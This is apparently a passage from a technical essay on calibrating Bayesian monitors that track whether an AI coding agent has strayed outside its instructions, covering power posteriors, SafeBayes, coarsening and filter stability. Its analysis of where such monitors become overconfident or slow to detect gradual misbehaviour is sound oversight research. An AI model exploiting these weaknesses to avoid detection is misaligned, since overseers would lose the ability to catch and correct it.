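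It is debatable whether Bayes' rule is at fault. Yang and Zhu acknowledge the view that the posterior correctly summarises the evidence under the stated assumptions, so the fault lies with the user who left out the true model, but they argue that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method of inference. Where the fault lies hardly matters for a monitor, because its designers cannot list everything an agent might do, and someone will act on the number it reports.

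### Evidence from evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu's work grew out of a problem biologists face when they compare DNA from several species to infer their evolutionary tree. Biologists pair each candidate tree with a model of how DNA changes over time. This model is never quite right, so even the tree with the correct branches is a wrong statistical model. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave a probability of 0.9999 to one tree for five species of great apes, using only 739 positions in the DNA. Probabilities of 100% later became so common that biologists usually report only the lower ones. Some of these results must be wrong, because different analyses of the same data can strongly support conflicting trees.

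The star-tree paradox is the best-known example. Suppose three species split from a common ancestor at the same moment. Three trees are possible in which two of the species are more closely related to each other than to the third, and each tree should get a probability of one third because the data favour none of them. In simulations, however, one tree sometimes received strong support. Steel and Matsen proved in *The Bayesian 'star paradox' persists for long finite sequences* that the problem remains even with very long DNA sequences, contrary to what simulations by Kolaczkowski and Thornton had suggested. Falconnet (2009), in *Priors for the Bayesian star paradox*, extended the proof to a wider class of priors.

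Yang and Zhu also simulated a case closer to ordinary research, in which the true tree was among the candidates but the assumed model left out differences in how fast parts of the DNA change. More data at first made confident errors more common. A wrong tree received more than 99% probability in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 positions and in 16.6% with 10,000. The rate then fell to 9.7% with 100,000 positions and to zero with a million.

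### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

Another possible explanation for the overconfident trees is that positions in DNA influence each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent positions. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause. If it were, probabilities should be more extreme for protein-coding DNA, where this influence should be stronger, but the evidence suggests the opposite. Dependence between observations is more of a concern with coding agents, since a single decision to use a settings file can make the indicator fire three times.

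If a monitor receives k copies of each observation and treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by each observation's likelihood ratio k times instead of once. With even prior odds, this multiplies the log-odds by k. Suppose the agent makes ten decisions, each producing three identical readings, and seven of the decisions trigger the indicator. The correct log-odds are 1.622, which gives a belief of 0.84, but the monitor computes 3 × 1.622 = 4.866, which gives a belief of 0.99.

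This error can happen even when no state is missing from the monitor's model. If the agent is within its instructions and each decision triggers the indicator with probability 0.4, at least seven out of ten decisions will trigger it in 5.5% of runs. The monitor will then be more than 99% sure that the agent is outside its instructions. If the monitor started from even odds and counted the evidence correctly, it would be this sure of the wrong answer in at most about 1% of runs with an obedient agent.

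Multiplying the log-odds by a positive number k doesn't change their sign, so the monitor still favours the same state, and with enough decisions it will still reach the right one. If k is the same in every run, the ranking of runs doesn't change either. But k is likely to vary between runs, and repeated counting can then make the ranking wrong. For example, an agent that reopens the same file repeatedly would look more suspicious than one that opens it once, even if both made the same decision. If the designers knew k, they could correct the error exactly by dividing the log-odds by k. Power posteriors apply a similar correction.

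### Intervals that are too narrow

Some monitors estimate a quantity instead of choosing between states. For example, a monitor might estimate an agent's long-run average suspicion score and report a 95% credible interval, a range that, according to the model, has a 95% probability of containing the true average. If the model is correct and meets some standard conditions, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that such an interval also contains the true value in about 95% of large datasets.

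*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that this guarantee fails when the model is wrong. The interval narrows around the closest model, but its width may be wrong. Its simplest example is a model that assumes normally distributed data with a variance of 1 when the true variance is different.

Suppose the true variance is 4 but the monitor assumes it is 1. After n independent scores, the monitor reports the average plus or minus 1.96/√n as its 95% interval. The actual standard deviation of that average is 2/√n, so the interval extends only 0.98 standard deviations to each side. If the average is normally distributed, the interval contains the true average only about 67% of the time. More data won't help, because the interval and the actual error shrink at the same rate. If the true variance were below 1, the interval would be too wide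 and would contain the true average more than 95% of the time.

A rule with a threshold has the same problem. Suppose an overseer wants to pause the agent if its average score is above 5, and the true average is exactly 5. In 1% of runs, a monitor with the correct variance would be more than 99% sure that the average is above 5. With the assumed variance of 1, the monitor is that sure in about 12% of runs, and in another 12% it is just as sure that the average is below 5.

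The estimate can still be good. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) studies a case where the belief converges to the true parameter at the best possible rate, but its intervals can have the wrong coverage no matter how much data there is.

### When a wrong model does no harm

According to Gelman and Shalizi, the effect of a wrong model on the quantity of interest can range "from non-existent to profound". The monitor can still answer its question correctly if the wrong model closest to the truth gives the right answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) give an example from regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on another. A method that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still find the true relationship, because the closest model has the right relationship and is wrong only about how the errors are distributed. *Inconsistency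 of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) calls tasks of this kind "KL-associated". In linear models, they include predicting with small squared error.

In the running example, the listed rates are 0.4 for W and 0.6 for O, so W is the closer model when the true rate is below 0.5 and O is closer when it is above. If agents within their instructions always trigger the indicator less than half the time, and agents outside them always trigger it more than half the time, the monitor will eventually identify the right state even if both listed rates are wrong. But if an obedient agent has to repair a badly organised project, it may open so many unmentioned files that the indicator fires 55% of the time. O is then the closer model, and each further step tends to make the monitor more certain of the wrong answer.

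Even when the closest model gives the right answer, the probabilities along the way can be wrong. If the true rates are 0.45 and 0.55, each firing should add 0.20 to the log-odds, but the monitor adds 0.405. After seven firings and three silences, its belief in O is 0.84 when it should be 0.69. A rule that stops the agent when the belief in O passes 0.9 would stop it after six more firings than silences. With the correct rates, it would take eleven more.

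## Does giving each observation less weight cure the overconfidence?

Halving the weight of every observation almost exactly corrects the overconfidence of a monitor that assumes firing rates of 0.4 and 0.6 when the true rates are 0.45 and 0.55. Statisticians generalize this correction by raising every likelihood to a power η before applying Bayes' rule. It works when the monitor gives too much weight to evidence that favours the right state, but it doesn't help when the evidence favours the wrong one.

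### The power posterior

The power posterior gives each state s a probability proportional to

prior(s) × likelihood(s)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the belief stays at the prior. Using a value in between is often called tempering. In the running example, each firing adds η × 0.405 to the log-odds of O, and each silence subtracts the same amount. With η = 0.5, the sample run of seven firings and three silences gives a belief of 0.69 instead of 0.84, which is correct if the true rates are 0.45 and 0.55.

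Some other errors have an exact remedy. If the monitor receives k copies of every observation, the right power for the likelihood is 1/k. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 but the monitor assumes β = 1, the monitor gives the evidence too little weight, and the right power is 2.

The power posterior is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all possible beliefs b, it is the one that minimises

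the sum over s of b(s) × log(b(s)/prior(s)) − η × the sum over s of b(s) × log likelihood(s)

The first sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the belief from the prior, so it penalises moving away from the prior. The second rewards putting probability on states that fit the data. A larger η lets the belief move further from the prior for the same improvement in fit. *Belief at Risk* proves the formula above for a filter by setting the derivative to zero, which gives log b(s) = log prior(s) + η × log likelihood(s) + a constant, and then taking exponentials.

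Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, draw on an earlier argument that this weighting has a principled basis. If none of the listed states is true, the likelihood under each state isn't really the probability of the data, but it can still serve as a loss, a measure of how badly that state fits. Updating coherently with a loss leads to the power posterior, but coherence doesn't determine η because it doesn't fix the scale of the loss relative to the prior.

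### A fixed power delays false certainty

Suppose the monitor watching the agent with the broken tool uses η = 0.1. After 1,000 steps, its log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.28 instead of 12.8. It is more than 99% sure of one state in fewer than 1 in 2,000 runs, compared with 73% of runs under Bayes' rule. But the standard deviation still grows with the square root of the number of steps. By 100,000 steps it reaches 12.8, and the monitor is more than 99% sure in 72% of runs.

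In general, a fixed power postpones this false certainty by a factor of 1/η², which is 100 for η = 0.1, but makes genuine evidence accumulate more slowly by a factor of only 1/η. If the agent really is in O, the average log-odds reach 4.6, a belief of 99%, after 57 steps under Bayes' rule and after 567 steps with η = 0.1. That delay could be worth accepting when monitoring very long runs, but it would be too long for an agent that can do damage within 100 steps.

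An overseer could make the same trade-off by raising the threshold for stopping the agent and leaving the monitor unchanged. For example, the rule "stop the agent when the belief in O passes 0.9" requires log-odds of 2.2. With η = 0.1, the monitor reaches that threshold after 55 more firings than silences, whereas an ordinary Bayesian monitor needs only 6. The ordinary monitor would stop the same runs at the same steps if its threshold were log-odds of 22, a belief of about 0.9999999997.

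This holds whenever there are two fixed states and every run has the same prior, because the power then multiplies the evidence in every run by the same positive number. Tempering can therefore improve the monitor's calibration but not its ranking of the runs.

The equivalence fails if the hidden state can change, because the prediction step pulls the log-odds toward zero by the same rule whatever η is. With a 0.05 chance of switching at each step, an ordinary filter's belief in O passes 0.9 after twelve firings in a row. With η = 0.1, the weakened evidence can't push that belief above 0.60, even if the indicator fires at every step. A designer who tempers the evidence in such a filter also has to reconsider the switching probability and the alarm threshold.

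It can also fail with three or more states. Suppose that in one run O's log-likelihood is 2 below W's and 10 above a third state's, and in another run it is 1.2 below both. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives O a slightly higher probability in the second run (0.13 against 0.12). When each observation is given a weight of η = 0.1, O has a higher probability in the first run (0.39 against 0.31).

### SafeBayes

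A designer with many labelled runs could try different values of the power η until the monitor's stated probabilities matched how often runs went outside their instructions. Most published methods instead choose η from the observations, without labels.

SafeBayes, which Grünwald and van Ommen study in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, chooses the power by testing predictions in sequence:

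1. List candidate powers, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 0.004.
2. For each power and each observation, compute the power posterior from the earlier observations only.
3. Draw one state at random from that posterior, and score it by the negative log of the probability it gave to the observation. Average this score over all possible draws.
4. Add up the scores for each power and choose the power with the lowest total.

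Scoring one randomly drawn state at a time is important because it reveals when the belief is spread over bad models. A more conventional Bayesian method would score the average of the states' predictions, which can hide the problem because an average of wrong models can predict better than any model in it. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. When they tried the conventional score in their experiments, the resulting powers were close to 1 and predictions didn't improve.

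The main experiment was a regression problem with up to 50 or 100 inputs, only four of which mattered. Half the data points were ordinary, and the other half were "easy" points, with every input and the outcome exactly zero. The model wrongly assumed the same amount of noise at every point, but the version of it closest to the truth still had the right relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

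Standard Bayesian inference favoured models with too many inputs on this problem, predicted poorly and overestimated its own accuracy. It recovered only with much more data, and needed more still when the list grew from 50 inputs to 100. SafeBayes soon found the right number of inputs. It needed about twice as much data as it did without the easy points, which is reasonable when half the data carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard inference.

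Grünwald and van Ommen describe their wrong-model setup as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same problem. The supporting theory requires bounded likelihood ratios, which the running example satisfies, and it applies only to an average of the beliefs held at every step so far, not to the latest belief.

SafeBayes is also unsuitable for the broken-tool case. W and O predict this agent equally badly, so a state drawn at random scores 0.714 per step on average, whatever the belief. Every power therefore has the same expected total, and chance decides which one SafeBayes selects. SafeBayes is designed to move the belief to the closest wrong model, and it cannot detect that two models are tied and that the belief should stay at 0.5.

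### Matching information

Holmes and Walker set η so that the expected information gain from one observation is the same in two situations. In the first, the data come from the real process and the monitor raises the likelihood to the power η. In the second, the data come from the best-fitting version of the model and the monitor uses Bayes' rule.

They measure information by the slope of the log-likelihood, which shows how hard an observation pushes an estimate up or down. Let D(x) be the squared slope for observation x, averaged over the prior. Then

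η = the square root of (the average of D over data from the fitted model / the average of D over the real data)

If the model is right, the averages agree in large samples and η approaches 1. If the real data vary more than the model predicts, η falls below 1.

In one example, the model is a Poisson distribution, which assumes that counts have a variance equal to their mean, but the actual counts have a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44. With the example's prior, the formula gives a power of about 0.68, which reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. An interval of the right width would need a power of 3.33/14.44 ≈ 0.23. The formula gives a higher power because it is designed to equalize information gain, not to produce correct intervals.

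The method would do nothing for the running example's indicator. It needs a quantity that can vary continuously, so the monitor would first have to replace its two states with an unknown firing rate. Even then, a yes-or-no indicator that fires with probability p always has variance p(1 − p), so the data can never be more variable than the fitted model allows, and the formula returns exactly 1, which leaves the weights unchanged. The method also treats observations one at a time, so it misses the repeated counting when one decision triggers the indicator three times.

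### Matching the coverage of intervals

The monitor that estimated an agent's average suspicion score assumed a variance of 1 when the true variance was 4, and its 95% intervals contained the true average only 67% of the time. A power of 1/4 doubles their width and restores the 95%. Syring and Martin's general posterior calibration, from *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015), searches for such a power without knowing the true variance:

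1. Fit the model to the original data and record the best estimate.
2. Make many artificial datasets of the same size by drawing from the original observations with replacement.
3. Compute a 95% interval from each artificial dataset, using the current η.
4. Count how many intervals contain the estimate from step 1. If fewer than 95% do, lower η. If more than 95% do, raise it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with smaller and smaller adjustments.

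The method treats the original data as the real world, so the estimate from step 1 serves as the true value. One example with 100 observations and 200 artificial datasets took less than five seconds on a desktop computer. That is fast enough for setting up a monitor, but probably not for recalculating η at every step.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares this method with SafeBayes, information matching and a method by Lyddon and colleagues that matches the spread of the power posterior to that of a resampled estimate. It measures how often each method's 95% regions contained the right value.

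All four methods did well when the model was only slightly wrong. When the variance was badly wrong, as in the suspicion-score example, SafeBayes and information matching chose powers that were too high, and their coverage fell well below 95%. The other two methods kept coverage near 95%. In a regression where the noise depended strongly on one of the inputs, only Syring and Martin's method kept it there. Heavy-tailed noise made much less difference.

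Every method failed on the last problem, which used a badly wrong logistic regression to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. The estimate was biased, and a power changes the width of an interval rather than its centre. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, prove more generally that in large samples a fixed power η divides the variance of the belief by η and leaves its average where it was.

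Wu and Martin fixed the medical example by dropping the logistic model and replacing the likelihood with a loss that counted how often a proposed cutoff misclassified patients. The belief was then about the cutoff itself. With this change, Syring and Martin's method reached 95% coverage, while SafeBayes still chose powers that were too high. A monitor's designers could do something similar if they cared about one clear quantity, such as the agent's rate of unauthorised file access, and had no good model of the rest of its behaviour.

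Wu and Martin recommend Syring and Martin's method overall, but they note that it has no formal proof, and they judged the methods by coverage, which this method directly targets. The method would need adapting for an agent, because resampling single steps would separate the three readings that came from one decision and make them look independent. Resampling whole decisions or whole runs would avoid this. Even then, one power can't suit both an agent that reopens files constantly and one that rarely does, so some robust filters give each observation its own weight.

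### A power that falls as the run gets longer

Raising the likelihood to a fixed power can't prevent false certainty in a long enough run, but a power that falls with the number of observations can. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive such a power from a coarsened posterior, which assumes only that the model produced data close to the observed data, not exactly the observed data as the standard posterior does.

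They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of observed frequencies. Since nobody knows how large the gap is, they give its upper limit an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The result is approximately a power posterior with

η = α/(α + n)

where n is the number of observations. The effective number of observations is η × n, which can never exceed α.

One example tests whether a laboratory experiment succeeds exactly half the time or at some other rate. Small errors in the procedure might shift the observed rate by about 0.02, so α is set to 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. When the actual rate was 0.51, ordinary Bayesian inference eventually rejected the hypothesis of one half, while the coarsened posterior kept favouring it. When the actual rate was 0.56, both rejected it. The method therefore ignores errors of about the expected size but still responds to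 larger ones.

Suppose that, for the monitor, α = 100 and the indicator fires with probability 0.55. Each step then adds an average of 0.041 to the ordinary log-odds of O.

| Steps | η | Effective observations | Average log-odds of O, Bayes' rule | Average log-odds of O, coarsened | Belief at the coarsened average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 4.05 | 2.03 | 0.88 |
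| 1,000 | 0.091 | 90.9 | 40.5 | 3.69 | 0.976 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 99.0 | 405 | 4.01 | 0.982 |
| Limit | 0 | 100 | no limit | 4.05 | 0.983 |

Coarsening cures the fair-coin paradox. For the broken tool, the standard deviation of the log-odds peaks at 2.03 after 100 steps, when the monitor is more than 99% sure of one state or the other in about 2% of runs. The standard deviation then falls to 1.17 after 1,000 steps and 0.40 after 10,000, so the monitor's belief moves back toward 50%.

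Giving each observation less weight helps less with the obedient agent in the badly organised project, whose indicator also fires 55% of the time. The monitor's belief in O still rises to 0.983, which is wrong and high enough to trigger most alarms. Lowering α to 50 would hold it at 0.88. But for an agent that really is in O and fires at the expected rate of 0.6, the average log-odds could then never exceed 4.05, so the monitor's belief in O would level off at 0.983 too. The designer has to decide in advance how large a departure from the model to tolerate. Miller and Dunson's formula links α = 50 to an expected shift of 0.1 in the firing rate, which is half the distance between W and O.

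Unlike a fixed power, coarsening can change the ranking of runs of different lengths. For example, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of 12.2 for a run of 100 steps with 65 firings and 24.3 for a run of 1,000 steps with 530 firings. Coarsening with α = 100 reverses the order, giving 6.1 for the shorter run and 2.2 for the longer one. This is probably the better order, since a firing rate of 0.65 is much harder to explain by a small error in the model than a rate of 0.53.

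The falling power slows detection if the agent changes partway through. Suppose firings and silences balance over the first 1,000 steps, and the agent then moves outside its instructions. Under Bayes' rule with a fixed state, the average log-odds reach the 0.9 threshold 28 steps later. With α = 100, this takes 409 steps, because the first 1,000 observations still count toward n.

In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2026) criticise coarsening on other grounds. Finding a suitable threshold can mean running a slow simulation dozens of times, the method has no formal guarantee of correctness, and it failed in some of their simple test cases. The computing time matters less for a two-state monitor, which can compute its belief directly, but the lack of a guarantee still applies. Miller and Dunson also acknowledge that the belief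 may be too vague if the model turns out to be better than expected.

### How fast can the power fall?

Theory for powers chosen from the data was scarce until recently. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, prove results that hold however the power depends on the data. They concern beliefs about a continuous parameter, under regularity conditions, and identify two thresholds for a power that falls toward zero:

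- If η falls more slowly than 1/n, the belief still concentrates on the closest model and approaches a normal distribution. At a rate of 1/n, this can fail.
- If η falls more slowly than 1/√n, the average of the belief is also as good an estimate, in large samples, as the parameter value that maximises the likelihood.

Coarsening's power falls at the rate of 1/n, so its belief never fully concentrates, as Miller and Dunson intended.

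Ray and colleagues also simulated several ways of choosing the power η in a regression that left out a relevant input. SafeBayes chose powers that settled near a constant as the data grew. Bayesian cross-validation, which picks the power that best predicts each observation from all the others, chose powers that fell roughly as fast as 1/n. Two reasonable methods can choose very different powers for the same wrong model, so a designer can't assume that a power chosen from short runs will suit long ones.

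The same two rates matter for a monitor with two fixed states, for simpler reasons. If one state is closer to the truth, the tempered log-odds grow in proportion to η × n, so they keep growing if η falls more slowly than 1/n. If the states are equally wrong, the standard deviation of the log-odds is proportional to η × √n, so it stays bounded if η falls at least as fast as 1/√n. If the power η falls at a rate between these two, the monitor can settle on the better state when there is one without becoming certain when the states are equally wrong.

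For example, setting η = 1/√n keeps the standard deviation of the log-odds for the broken tool at 0.405 however long the run is, which corresponds to beliefs of about 0.4 to 0.6. But if the agent is in O from the start, the average log-odds take 734 steps to reach the threshold for a belief of 0.9, compared with 28 under Bayes' rule.

### Predictions barely change, but beliefs do

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that once there is enough data, a monitor usually can't choose the power by checking which one best predicts the agent's next action, though this check would be convenient because it needs no labels. When the belief has concentrated around one parameter value, averaging predictions over the belief gives nearly the same result as using that value alone. The power changes how tightly the belief surrounds the value but hardly affects the average prediction.

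Simulations of 1,000 datasets at each sample size, with powers from 0.01 to 100, confirmed this. Even with moderately large samples, predictions were almost equally accurate across a wide range of powers, so the search for the best power had no stable answer. The same happened with a misspecified regression. The choice of power matters more in small samples. If an indicator happens not to fire in the first few steps, a very high power makes the monitor predict that it never will, and a lower power avoids this mistake.

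The power η can greatly change the monitor's belief about the hidden state while barely changing its prediction of the next observation. Suppose the monitor estimates an indicator's firing rate, starting from a uniform prior, and the indicator fires 550 times in 1,000 steps. The predicted probability that it fires at the next step is 0.550 with η = 1 and 0.549 with η = 0.1. But the probability that the underlying rate is above 0.5 is 0.999 with η = 1 and only 0.84 with η = 0.1. If the monitor's alarm depends on that second probability, the choice of η can decide whether it goes off, and predictive accuracy gives almost no guidance on which η to choose because the predictions are nearly identical.

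McLatchie and colleagues' theorem excludes coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate, and it doesn't apply to the broken tool, where two states are tied for closest. Where the theorem does apply, tempering can't fix miscalibration that comes from the closest model, because the power posterior's predictions will be miscalibrated too, whatever the power.

*Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers* (Thomas and Corander, 2019) shows that choosing a power for its predictions can leave beliefs far too uncertain. The model in its example assumed normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the real standard deviation was about 3. After 1,000 observations, the best power for prediction was about one millionth. Predictions then matched the data well, but only because uncertainty about the average made up for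 the noise the model underestimated. The belief about the average had a standard deviation of about 3, although 1,000 observations are enough to estimate it to within about 0.1.

When the real data came from a distribution with heavier tails, raising the likelihood to a power didn't make the model fit, whatever the power. Even at the best power, a classifier trained to tell real data from simulated data could still separate them. Tempering therefore doesn't replace testing the model, and a monitor may need to do both.

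Applying a power leaves the two-state monitor's ranking of runs unchanged, but applying one to beliefs about a neural classifier's weights can change that classifier's ranking, because each setting of the weights makes different predictions and the power changes how they combine. In *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, Pitas and Arbel (2023) tested different powers on image classifiers. Powers well above 1 almost always gave the best accuracy, and on most datasets better calibration came with lower accuracy.

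### Tempering a language model's probabilities

A monitor of a language-model agent rarely has a likelihood to temper. Dixon's filter in *Belief at Risk* tempers a language model's stated probabilities instead. If b′(s) is the predicted belief in state s and q(s) is the language model's probability for that state, the filter sets

new b(s) proportional to q(s)^η × b′(s)

The filter ignores the language model's answers at η = 0 and gives them full weight at η = 1. Dixon recommends values below 1 because the answers may be overconfident.

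The experiment tracks financial markets, not an agent's intent. The hidden states are four market conditions (risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis), and the evidence includes daily share prices from 2021 to 2025. The neutral state was the most probable on 84% of days, and the probabilities of the two worst states rose during the tariff turmoil of spring 2025. These results are plausible, but nobody can observe the true market condition, so Dixon checks calibration against labels built from market behaviour. The paper's table of experimental settings doesn't give the value of η, which makes it hard to judge what tempering contributed.

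A deeper problem with using such answers as likelihoods is that they already include some prior. A language model that estimates the probability of a state after reading the evidence is giving a posterior, and the filter then multiplies this by its own prior. If the filter does this at every step, it counts the language model's prior each time.

Suppose a language model judges each step of a coding agent's run separately, using a prior probability of 1.9% that the agent is outside its instructions. When a step contains no evidence either way, the model correctly outputs 0.019. A fixed-state filter that treats this output as a likelihood subtracts 3.94 from the log-odds of O. Ten such steps subtract 39.4, which makes the monitor practically certain that the agent is obedient, even though none of the steps contained any evidence.

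Evidence against the agent can count in its favour. If the indicator fires, the language model should raise its answer from 1.9% to 2.8%. But the filter lowers the log-odds of O whenever the answer is below one half, so it subtracts 3.54 when it should add 0.405. Tempering with η = 0.1 reduces the subtraction to 0.354, but no positive η can turn it into an addition.

The remedy is to remove the language model's prior before using its answer. If the designers know the prior, they can divide q(s) by it, which gives a quantity proportional to the likelihood. They could estimate the prior by asking the model for the same probabilities without the evidence, although the model may not use that prior consistently. Or they could ask the model directly how much more probable the observed step is under O than under W. With either method, the result may still be too strong, and raising it to a power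 below 1 can then weaken it.

Neither remedy is enough if the language model rereads the whole transcript at every step. In a ten-step run, its ten answers together count the first step's evidence ten times and the last step's only once. Raising each answer to the power 1/10 would correct the weight of the first step but leave the last with a tenth of its proper weight. The filter should use the change in the language model's log-odds from one step to the next, which removes both the repeated evidence and the repeated prior if the answers are consistent.

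## Do modelling errors build up over a long run?

When a monitor treats the hidden state as fixed, every error stays in its log-odds for the rest of the run. Allowing the state to change makes old errors fade, and under some conditions the error in the monitor's belief is bounded. But genuine evidence fades too, so the monitor can miss an agent that misbehaves slowly.

### How old errors fade

Suppose two monitors watch the same agent with the same model, but one starts with a belief of 0.5 in O and the other with 0.1. Their log-odds are 2.2 apart. If the state is fixed, each observation adds the same amount to both log-odds, so the gap stays at 2.2 however long the run lasts. Their probabilities can become close only if both approach 0 or both approach 1.

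The total variation distance between two beliefs is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. With two states, it is the difference between the probabilities they give to O, so these monitors start 0.4 apart.

Now suppose both monitors assume that the agent switches between W and O, in either direction, with probability 0.01 at each step. The prediction step becomes

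predicted belief in O = 0.01 + 0.98 × previous belief in O

Each prediction shrinks the distance between the two beliefs by 2%, so without new evidence it halves every 34 steps. The predicted belief always stays between 0.01 and 0.99. Even if the indicator fires at every step, the updated belief levels off at 0.98.

A filter is stable if its starting belief eventually stops affecting its later beliefs. *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) describes two sources of stability. The hidden state may depend less and less on its past, and the observations may reveal enough about the state to correct a wrong starting belief. But updating on an observation can also move two beliefs further apart on average. In one of the paper's examples, with three states, the distance between two beliefs grows from 0.15 before an observation to an average of 0.186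 after it.

They prove that a filter is stable if prediction pulls beliefs together more strongly than any update can push them apart. The running example fails their test because 0.98 × 1.2 is 1.176, and the test requires a product below 1. Yet its filter is stable, because each prediction shrinks any gap in log-odds by at least 2% and each update leaves the gap unchanged. Tests of this kind are sufficient but not necessary for stability, so failing one doesn't prove that errors will build up.

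A stable monitor can also be inaccurate. If two monitors start with different beliefs but use the same wrong firing rates, their beliefs can converge on the same wrong answer.

Forgetting prevents the extreme certainty that the broken tool causes in a fixed-state monitor. With a switching probability of 0.01, the monitor is never more than 98% sure, and its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9 on roughly one step in eight. This is still often enough that a rule that stops the agent when the belief reaches 0.9 will eventually stop it.

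### A limit on the accumulated error

Using a wrong model is like using the right one and making a small new error after every step. Chigansky and van Handel (2007) explain in *Model Robustness of Finite State Nonlinear Filtering over the Infinite Time Horizon* that if the filter with the right model forgets its starting belief exponentially fast, it forgets each of these errors equally fast, so they cannot build up. Earlier studies had applied this argument to processes that change in discrete steps, and this paper develops a version for continuous time.

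Their theorem concerns a system that moves among a finite number of states in continuous time and is observed through random noise. It allows simultaneous errors in the starting belief, the switching rates and the link between states and observations. The average squared distance between the belief computed from the wrong model and the belief computed from the right one stays below a sum of three terms, one for each kind of error, and the term for the starting belief disappears in the long run. The theorem requires that every state can change directly into every other, so it doesn't cover a state that never changes. It guarantees that a nearly right model gives a nearly right belief, but it doesn't give numerical values for the constants that multiply the errors, so it can't be used to calculate how accurate the model needs to be.

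González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026), in *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification*, give a more explicit bound for errors in the dynamics, meaning the assumed rule for how the hidden state changes. It uses two quantities:

- ε is the largest distance that one prediction with the wrong dynamics can create, compared with a prediction from the same belief with the right dynamics.
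- C is the factor by which a full step, prediction and update together, is guaranteed to shrink an existing distance on average.

Each step adds at most ε. One step later at most C × ε of that error remains, then C² × ε, and so on. Adding up this series gives the limit on the average total variation distance in the long run:

ε / (1 − C)

With ε = 0.01 and C = 0.9, the limit is 0.1, so the monitor's belief is on average within 0.1 of the belief it would have with the right dynamics. If C is 0.99 instead, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The bound is useful only if C + ε is below 1.

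Suppose the agent switches with probability 0.02 per step and the monitor assumes 0.01. The two predictions then differ by at most ε = 0.01. The true dynamics multiply distances between beliefs by 0.96, so C is at most 0.96 and the limit is 0.25. This worst-case limit leaves out any help from the observations. González and colleagues show that informative observations can reduce C, and can bring it below 1 even when prediction alone doesn't bring beliefs closer together.

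The bound has two further conditions. The first is that updates must not push the two beliefs apart on average. This always holds with two states and correct firing rates, because the observations tend to pull the wrong belief toward the right one. It can fail with more states or continuous quantities. In one example, the right belief is a normal distribution with variance 1, and the wrong belief has a mean 2 units away. On average, an update reduces the distance between the beliefs by 0.26 if the wrong belief has a variance of 2, but increases it slightly if that variance is 0.1. For a single normally distributed quantity, González and colleagues prove that overstating the variance always meets this condition. This supports covariance inflation, which some robust filters use to widen their stated uncertainty.

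The second condition is that the observation model is correct.

The number of states also matters. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, prove a similar limit for a filter that has the right model but simplifies its belief after every step to save computation. They warn that forgetting can become extremely slow when a monitor tracks many facts together. If ten yes-or-no facts each change independently with probability 0.01, the error in the belief about any one fact is guaranteed to shrink by 2% per step, but the guaranteed shrinkage for the joint belief about all ten is at most about one part in ten million. Storing a separate belief for each fact restores the 2% guarantee. A designer who adds facts to the monitor therefore has a reason to track them separately, although this loses any information about how they are connected.

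### When the observation model is wrong too

González and colleagues consider a sensor that engineers can calibrate more accurately than the system it observes. But a monitor's observation model of an AI agent includes how often an agent in W or O would touch an unmentioned file, and nobody can measure that for an agent whose intent is unknown. The ε/(1 − C) bound therefore doesn't apply to the monitor, however well its designers know the switching rate.

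Suppose the two-state monitor's weight for each observation is off by at most e. Each step adds at most e to the error in its log-odds, and each prediction then removes at least 2% of the accumulated error, so the error never exceeds e/0.02 = 50e. In a fixed-state monitor, the error could grow by e at every step without limit.

An error of 0.01 per observation can shift the log-odds by at most 0.5. But if the true firing rates are 0.45 and 0.55 and the monitor assumes 0.4 and 0.6, the error is 0.205 per observation and the limit is about 10. That limit is larger than the full range of the monitor's log-odds, so it provides no guarantee.

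More general theorems have the same difficulty. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study systems that learn what people want while tracking a hidden state, such as a user's goals. They bound the average error in the belief when both the dynamics and the observation model are wrong, provided that the true model belongs to the assumed class and that

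α = (1 − overlap of the transitions) × (4 − 3 × overlap of the observations) < 1

The overlap is the probability shared by the distributions of the two states that differ most. In the running example it is 0.02 for the transitions and 0.8 for the observations, so α is 0.98 × 1.6 ≈ 1.57 and the theorem's condition fails. Meeting the condition would require a switching probability above 0.1875 per step. The monitor would then forget past evidence so quickly that its belief in O could not pass 0.73 even if the indicator fired at every step, and an alarm set at 0.9 would never go off.

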